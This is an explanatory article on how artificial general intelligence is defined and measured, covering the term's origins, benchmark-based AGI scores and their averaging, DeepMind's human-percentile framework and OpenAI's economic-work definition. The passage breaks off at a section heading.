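# What counts as artificial general intelligence: versatility, transfer to untrained tasks, and the choice between a threshold and a scale

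## Where does the term AGI come from, and what is it used to mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are broad as well as strong. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs well only on the kind of task it was built or trained for, such as playing chess. People who use the term AGI mean different things by it. Some mean a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Others mean one that can do most paid work, or one that can quickly learn to do things it wasn't trained to do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) states that no agreed definition exists, and there is no agreed test either. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a threshold (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

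### An old ambition

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding application for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that calling this a conjecture spared them the need to support it. Bender, a linguist and persistent critic of the AI industry, considers the name a marketing term from its first use. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, gives a kinder account, in which McCarthy wanted to distinguish work on reasoning and logic from cybernetics, the existing study of control and communication in animals and machines. In both accounts, the founders were aiming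 at intelligence as a whole.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) write in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that AI researchers made many attempts at the field's original goal of human-level general intelligence, then largely settled for systems that match or beat people at one specific task. Their standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing else until programmers rewrote much of it. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but to move its technology into insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram it and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new kind of task.

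Computers' success at chess was especially awkward because prominent researchers had treated the game as a yardstick for intelligence in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) collects the evidence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would put machine "ultra-intelligence" within close reach. Newell and his co-authors had also cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, and this proved the better forecast.

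### Who coined the term

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By AGI he meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and usable in almost any military or industrial work that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require them to be conscious or to resemble a brain. He cared whether they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He thought weapons development in the Cold War had been slowed less by any shortage of materials than by its dependence on people, who tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars.

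Gubrud's definition requires that a system can reason with general knowledge and that it can replace people at work. Later writers have tended to keep only one of these requirements.

The term reached a wider public through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this title would annoy people, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody had offered anything better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

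The term AGI was in use by August 2002. In the chapter *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and AGI as a system that acquires a very wide range of knowledge and skills on its own. This already differed from Gubrud's idea of a system that can replace human workers, because a system that meets Voss's description might start out unable to do any job.

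Springer finally published the book in 2005 by Goertzel's account, though the usual citation gives 2007. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had no name, and they openly set it against "run-of-the-mill" AI research. Their group was small and had little standing. Goertzel told Musser (2026), for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the lean years of the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". By 2009 the group could hold a workshop at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap, which led to the article by Adams and colleagues.

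Goertzel has never defended the phrase very strongly. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool. "General" overstates the case, since every real system will be better at some problems than others. "Intelligence" has many definitions, of which Legg and a colleague once collected more than seventy. But the phrase had an obvious link to "AI" and echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others.

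### Strong AI, human-level AI, superintelligence

AGI is sometimes confused with "strong AI", a term with two meanings. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided it, partly because they thought it needlessly dismissive to call a program like Deep Blue "weak AI". They also knew that philosophers already used "strong AI" in a different sense. John Searle used it for a thesis about minds, which Goertzel paraphrases as the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. A person can reject that thesis and still expect AGI, as Gubrud's indifference to consciousness shows.

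"Human-level AI" describes a level of ability measured against that of people, and many authors treat it as a synonym for AGI. But people differ enormously, and Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average over everyone. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Superintelligence lies well above that point. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in every intellectual activity and could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" wherever they had said "artificial intelligence", a change Tewari objects to. If this usage spreads, a word for a hypothetical extreme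 will also cover ordinary government software such as spam filters.

The meaning of "AGI" has shifted in the same direction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

### Breadth and strength are separate

Distinguishing generality from performance clears up much of this confusion. Generality, or versatility, is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. The calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so its performance is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. The early language models were general, because a user could ask them for almost anything expressible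 in words, but they performed poorly and could barely put a sentence together.

A system can therefore improve on one dimension but not the other. A chess engine that beats the champion by a wider margin, for example, is no closer to AGI. Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the early language models because generality alone is enough. Most definitions also require a minimum level of performance, and much of the dispute is about where to set it.

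Breadth alone can also be a misleading sign of general intelligence. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", made by bolting many narrow programs together, that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would lack transfer, the use of what a system learned on some tasks to do others that nobody trained it on. A person who has learned to drive a car can make a start on driving a tractor, but the kludge would need a separate tractor program. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, raises the same difficulty for any definition that simply counts tasks, since a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting the definition without having what it was meant to capture.

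### How a language model learns, and how people test it

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models or are built around one. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, software compares them with the real words and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, to make the right words more likely. Guessing well takes more than grammar. For example, continuing the sentence "The capital of Peru is" requires some geography. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems where software rewards a correct solution.

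Those internal numbers normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A person types a request, called the prompt, and the model adds a likely next word to the text, repeating this step until the answer is complete. Anything it works out along the way is lost afterwards unless other software saves it. This is why people debating AGI so often discuss continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after training has ended.

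One common way to adapt a trained model to a new job is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as legal contracts, and so changes the numbers inside the model. The other is to put examples in the prompt, which leaves those numbers unchanged. A user can paste in three customer letters marked "angry" or "satisfied" and add an unmarked fourth, and the model will usually label it.

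Kriuk thinks both methods count against calling such models general. He calls a system narrow if a human has to rewrite its prompt or retrain it whenever circumstances change, however many things it can do. This is an unusual use of "narrow", and it would make the same model narrow in one job and less narrow in another. But it draws attention to how much of the adjusting to a new task the machine does for itself, which a count of tasks doesn't measure.

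Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. If the training data included the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model that controls its input, memory and tools during a test.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize organisation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without verbal instructions and has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The AGI Society rightly reports both figures, since either alone would give a false picture of what the model can do.

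### The first pass-or-fail tests

Long before such benchmarks existed, people proposed single pass-or-fail tests for machines. Four of them still appear in almost every discussion of AGI.

In Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. MIRI describes a version in which the machine must fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation. The assumption is that only something with general intelligence could keep up a human conversation. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing’s Test, Then What?*, lists the long-standing complaints that the test measures only behaviour, relies too heavily on language and has no grounding in the physical world.

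The coffee test addresses the last complaint. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, and Goertzel and others turned the prediction into a test. In a detailed version published by the Foresight Institute, the robot knocks, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. The test assumes that ordinary competence in an unfamiliar place draws on the whole of intelligence, and that an AGI needs a body or at least control of one, so a program that can only prove theorems would fail.

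Goertzel's robot student must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This assumes that a degree certifies the same thing in a machine as in a person. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, gives a reason to doubt this. Examiners design tests to tell human beings apart, so they take for granted the basic abilities that all human candidates share. A machine should also be tested on these abilities, such as finding the exam room.

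Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, or at least have the potential to automate the economically important ones. Nilsson assumed that these jobs together cover a wide enough range of human abilities to represent human ability in general. He also wanted one general-purpose system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than many special-purpose machines. MIRI ranked his test the hardest of the four and leaned towards it as a working definition, but expected to choose a new definition as AGI drew nearer.

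### Four families of definition

Current definitions build on these proposals, and many come from parties with a stake in them. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that these definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe. Fletcher and Khan also call companies' definitions political instruments, but they find more substance in the academic ones, which repeatedly include learning, transfer and action with limited resources. A company's stake in a definition is a good reason to examine the wording closely, but it doesn't make the wording wrong. OpenAI's definition, from its 2018 charter, is at least concrete enough to argue with.

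The table gives one definition from each main family. The last two were originally definitions of intelligence itself, one by Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 and the other by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. Others have since applied them to AGI.

| What makes a system an AGI | Representative wording | What a tester would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The range of human mental abilities | Systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans" (Adams and colleagues) | Performance on each kind of ability, compared with people |
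| Paid work | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's charter) | The share of jobs or work tasks that the system does better than people |
| Performance over all environments | The ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Success in reaching goals, combined over very many different settings |
| Learning of untrained tasks | Intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" (Chollet) | New skill gained for the built-in knowledge and experience used |

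## Is AGI the full range of a person's mental abilities?

The most detailed definition based on the range of human mental abilities comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025). It calls a system an AGI if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means generality and proficiency means performance. It uses people as the standard because they are the only available example of general intelligence. Its more than thirty authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for language models; and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the theory on which the definition rests.

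### How psychologists sorted mental abilities

That theory, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, classifies cognitive abilities and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well in a range of information-processing tasks. Nobody can observe such a property directly, so psychologists infer it from test scores.

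Their main tool is factor analysis. Suppose a thousand people each take twenty tests. For every pair of tests, a statistician works out how closely the scores rise and fall together. Vocabulary scores might closely track history scores, and scores for mentally rotating shapes might closely track those for mentally folding paper, with a weaker link between the two groups. The statistician can then describe most of the differences between people with a few underlying factors, one for each cluster of tests, and name each factor after what its tests seem to have in common.

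The clusters are linked, which Charles Spearman explained in 1904 by a general factor, *g*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies arranged the abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a face to a name. By the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one followed this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

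### From ten abilities to a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the broad ones in the middle layer. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, which they divide among narrower skills. A system that earns all the points has an "AGI score" of 100% and counts as an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
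|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
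| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

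Many of the test items are easy for people. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know this. In another, a user asks for an address they mentioned earlier that day. A third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which test-takers sort cards by an unstated rule, which they must infer from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on the skills tested by the last two items.

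The test items in *A Definition of AGI* are examples. The paper specifies tasks, lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time, and is meant to let anyone grade a model by hand. This keeps the definition from going out of date with a particular dataset, but two graders can therefore arrive at different totals. Some of the scoring rules are also coarse. In science, a model earns one point for proficiency in exactly one of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full two points for proficiency in any two, so a model with no proficiency in chemistry can still earn full points.

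GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, where training text is plentiful, and 28 of the other 70.

The profile describes only GPT-5 at one point in time. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) goes through the points GPT-5 lost and finds that some other systems already did better. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer. Sesame AI, a small company, had better voice models than any of the leading developers. On visual puzzles from Apple's SPACE benchmark, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8%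 to 70.8% in fifteen months, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, expects ordinary engineering to close all the gaps except long-term memory storage, which he thinks needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. He gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

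Scores for those newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) used GPT-5's ten scores to represent a frontier model. The 57% therefore describes a system more than a year old, and newer ones would probably gain some of the missing points. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would score above zero for inferring unstated rules. But the AGI Society notes that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and in a profile this uneven, a good score on one ability is weak evidence about the others.

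### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's total of 57% is the ordinary average of its ten scores, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 as percentages of full marks. Averaging lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A model that gained ten points in general knowledge would rise by as much as one that gained ten points in memory, even if the first already knew more than any person and the second remembered nothing.

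Other ways of combining the same numbers give very different answers. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Since one of GPT-5's scores is 0, the product and the mean are both 0. The minimum, which rates a system by its lowest score, is also 0. GPT-4 also gets 0 on both measures, so neither measure shows any progress towards AGI.

The geometric mean is also flawed, because it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 1% of full marks, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39%. If memory storage rose to 30%, the geometric mean would reach 54%, close to the ordinary average of 60%. A grader's decision about whether a model remembers almost nothing or nothing at all would therefore affect the overall score more than everything else in the profile.

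Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. To calculate one, he raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati calculates the average for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and then averages the results.

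By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's score falls from 58% at *p* = 1, the ordinary average, to 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and roughly zero at −0.5 and below. (Fourati's 58% is one point above the published total.) The geometric mean (*p* = 0) would normally be 0, and it comes out at 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth so that zeros don't break the formula.

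Fourati supports his score by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree. He argues more convincingly that in people, an extreme imbalance between abilities usually goes with impairment, and that in engineered systems, the weakest component often limits the whole. But his score penalizes imbalance severely. A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth would score 90% on the original scale and a little under 40% on his. The penalty would also grow as testers divided the abilities more finely, because they would find more zeros. When Fourati recalculates GPT-5's 70% for reasoning as a geometric mean of its five component skills, it drops to 5%, or to 19% with the original weights.

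Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage and so suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but concede that other weights would also be reasonable. The choice of weights matters even if the kind of average stays the same. Jolakoski and colleagues sort eight of the ten abilities into two groups and get 46.7% for GPT-5's fluid abilities and 66% for its crystallised ones, so anyone who thinks general intelligence is mainly fluid reasoning would rate GPT-5 lower.

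Under the paper's definition, the choice of average makes no difference at the top of the scale, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% by every method. The choice does affect estimates of how far away AGI is, and the published numbers can't support the claim that a system is "57% of the way" there.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives no total score. It too divides cognition into ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Shane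 Legg, who suggested the term AGI, is a co-author.

Both groups started from research on people, but their lists of ten differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the marks each to mathematics, literacy and speed. Burnell and colleagues do not treat mathematics or literacy as separate faculties, and they measure speed apart from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection. Their list includes metacognition and attention, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not count as separate abilities.

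The DeepMind procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private to prevent contamination and checked by outsiders. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might show that a system beats 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. DeepMind also recommends that testers report how uncertain each figure is, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question across attempts.

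In the AGI score, 100% stands for a well-educated adult, but the number reflects its authors' judgement of what such a person can do. Burnell and colleagues criticise previous efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their percentiles would make an important improvement by supplying one.

They set no official threshold for AGI, but they describe what certain profiles would mean. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in every respect. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone. They would want further scrutiny before concluding more than that.

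Most people would fail the middle condition. Half of all people are below the median on any given faculty, and if the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger because abilities tend to go together, but it is still a minority. A system could therefore be as capable as a typical person, with a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and not meet the condition. It could also miss full marks on the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that full marks represent a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything they test.

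The DeepMind framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Its authors judge that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Both frameworks borrow tests and categories from the study of people, but a test that measures reasoning in a person may measure something else in a machine. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, asks people to complete a pattern of shapes. Almost everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly, so differences in their scores reflect reasoning. In 2025 the best models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report that when testers described the same puzzles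 in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and overtook most people. This suggests that the picture version largely measured how well the models could see the shapes.

The example illustrates a limit of factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how people differ. An ability that everyone has to about the same degree barely shows up in the results, however essential it is. Ernest Davis's objection to giving machines a university exam applies here too. A list of how people differ may omit many of the abilities they share, and a machine can lack any of these.

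Krakauer raises the more basic problem that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the fact that people's abilities are correlated, not to how many abilities someone has. Adding up ten abilities therefore measures something else. He examined whether language models' scores show the same pattern as people's, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. The models' scores seem to show it even more strongly. On the eight benchmarks with enough data, every pair was positively correlated. For the 19 models that had taken all five of his core benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

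Krakauer himself gives good reasons not to read this as a machine version of *g*. People in a psychologist's sample are separate individuals from one population, while each new model is an attempt to improve on the last. Later models were better than early ones at everything, which alone would produce strong correlations between test scores. Models also learn from overlapping text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. The pattern weakened once companies began to specialise in reasoning. Among models released from September 2024 on, the leading factor accounted for 64% of the variation on a smaller set of tests, although only four models had complete scores.

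GPT-5's profile also fits the human pattern badly. People who excel at mathematics tend to have decent memories, which is why a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. Nobody could predict from GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics whether it would remember information from the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one instead of inferring one from another, so that a strength in one area can't conceal a gap elsewhere. To guard against contamination, they advise testers to reword questions or use similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can accomplish and are neutral about how it does it. They accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines and that machines have abilities people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing or hearing it. These points justify using the tests as a checklist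 of things people can do, but they don't establish that the scores predict how a machine will perform in jobs or situations outside the tests, the way *g* predicts performance for people. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to do the work that would show this.

### Notes, search engines and very long prompts

A person with a poor memory can keep a diary. Developers do something similar for language models by putting a lot of earlier material into the prompt or letting the model search documents and the web. If the user gets the right answer, it is fair to ask why the missing ability should count against the system.

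Hendrycks and colleagues call these arrangements "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. With a long prompt, a model uses working memory in place of long-term storage. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search makes up for unreliable recall, but fetching a fact from a database is different from learning it through experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

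Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because users will interact with the whole system anyway. They acknowledge this implies that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests would also no longer measure what they were meant to, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet isn't showing that it remembers them. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

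Whether to test a model with its tools depends on what the score is for. Diagnosing what the model lacks requires taking the tools away, but finding out what it can do requires leaving them in. The contortion argument is strongest as a practical prediction that substitutes for memory break down over weeks of work, since better tools could prove that prediction wrong. It is weaker as a rule about what counts, because the sample items for memory storage measure results, such as recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation, and a model that saved and consulted notes could produce many of those results.

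### Which person, and what about the body?

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, although an average adult would be a more obvious choice. They test knowledge and skills that educated people frequently have, and avoid a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that all such people know between them. By "well-educated" they mean having mastered the tested material, not having a degree. The items include calculus, the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many intelligent adults would fail them. They also acknowledge that the examples are tied to English and to a particular culture. Burnell and colleagues set the bar at secondary school because real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually acquire through education and develop fully only as adults. Both standards mix the ability to learn with knowledge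 already taught, and a system trained on most of the internet has a large advantage in the second.

This type of definition is also ambiguous about initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises it for its precise reference group and the century of test construction behind it, but points out that it leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. People decide for themselves which problem to work on next, and none of the ten abilities clearly requires a machine to do the same.

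Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Paralysis doesn't make a person's intelligence less general, which supports their choice, and on this view Wozniak's coffee test is partly a test of the robot's hands. But they don't apply the principle consistently. A model can earn points for a natural-sounding voice and for drawing circles quickly with a mouse, which depend as much on output as on thought. The DeepMind taxonomy includes control of a body or robot under generation, but leaves touch, smell and the sense of temperature for later versions because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve physical work for a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which would do almost every task better and more cheaply than people.

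## Is AGI the ability to do most paid work?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the replacement of human workers as separate from AGI, but OpenAI makes it central. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Nilsson's employment test was similar, but it required only that machines be able to do people's jobs, not that they do them better. Anyone applying OpenAI's definition has to make several decisions that the charter leaves open.

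### What counts as outperforming humans?

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs constant supervision. If a model drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it, the lawyer is still doing some of the work. But the charter sets no limit on how much help a system can get, and banning all help would be unreasonable, since human employees also get instructions, feedback and a manager's approval.

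Because "systems" is plural, the definition, read literally, could include a large collection of narrow programs, each better than people at one job, that together covered most work. This would be a well-made version of MIRI's Kludge AI. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular, and one system that does most jobs, unlike a collection, has to be general. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the phrase as "a highly autonomous system".

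The charter doesn't specify whether "outperform" means better quality, more speed or lower cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but a hundred times cheaper might win most of the customers. People also tend to soften the wording when they repeat it. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's definition as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Under that version, AI only has to match humans, and physical work such as cleaning, building and cooking no longer counts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) uses a definition restricted to intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that it leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

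"Humans" should mean people who do the job for a living. Most people can't do surgery at all, so a system could beat them at it and still be useless in an operating theatre. A tester must also decide whether the workers may use AI. If they may, the standard rises with every new model, and an autonomous system outperforms them only once they have nothing useful to add to the AI's work.

"Economically valuable" excludes unpaid work. Childcare counts when a childminder does it but not when a parent does, although the skills are the same.

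### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a clinic has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week. Each occupation involves ten kinds of task, and a new AI system does some of them better than the staff.

| Staff | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Weekly pay | Tasks the system does better | Hours those tasks take |
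|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clerks | 160 | $20 | $3,200 | 10 of 10 | 160 |
| 4 nurses | 160 | $40 | $6,400 | 5 of 10 | 40 |
| 2 surgeons | 80 | $120 | $9,600 | 3 of 10 | 8 |
| **Total** | **400** | | **$19,200** | **18 of 30** | **208** |

The system does 60% of the clinic's tasks better than people, and those tasks take 208 hours, or 52% of the total. The clinic pays $5,760 for those hours, which is 30% of its wage bill. The system can completely take over only the clerks' jobs, which are 40% of the jobs. It therefore does most of the clinic's paid work when measured by tasks or hours, but not when measured by jobs or wages.

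Each unit has a drawback. The share of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided, since splitting "filing" into five tasks would raise the system's score. Counting whole jobs is strict, because one task the system can't do keeps a job from counting as automated. It also misses that the system frees 40 hours of nursing a week, so the clinic could manage with one nurse fewer even though no nurse's job is fully automated. Weighting by wages fits "economically valuable" best, but it counts a surgeon's hour six times as much as a clerk's.

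### Work that disappears from the total

Suppose the clinic replaces its clerks with the system. The remaining staff do 20 kinds of task, and the system is better at eight of them, or 40%. Its share of the wage bill falls from 30% to 16%. The system is as capable as before, but it no longer passes by any of the four counts, because people are no longer paid to do the work it did best.

The research group Epoch AI tests AI models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task was reasonable for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but it means the average score leaves out a success.

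If software makes translation almost free, translation will make up a tiny part of the economy by value, however much of it machines do. AI also creates work, such as checking its output. If people keep moving into whatever machines do badly, a system might never outperform them at most of the remaining work.

One remedy is to fix the list of work at a particular date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to track inflation. The charter doesn't give a date, and old lists produce odd results. Most American workers in 1800 farmed, and machines have since taken over most of that labour. Tractors and harvesters would therefore do well on a list from 1800, even though people drive them. A claim that a system meets the charter's definition needs to specify a unit, a comparison group and a date.

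### Tests that use real work

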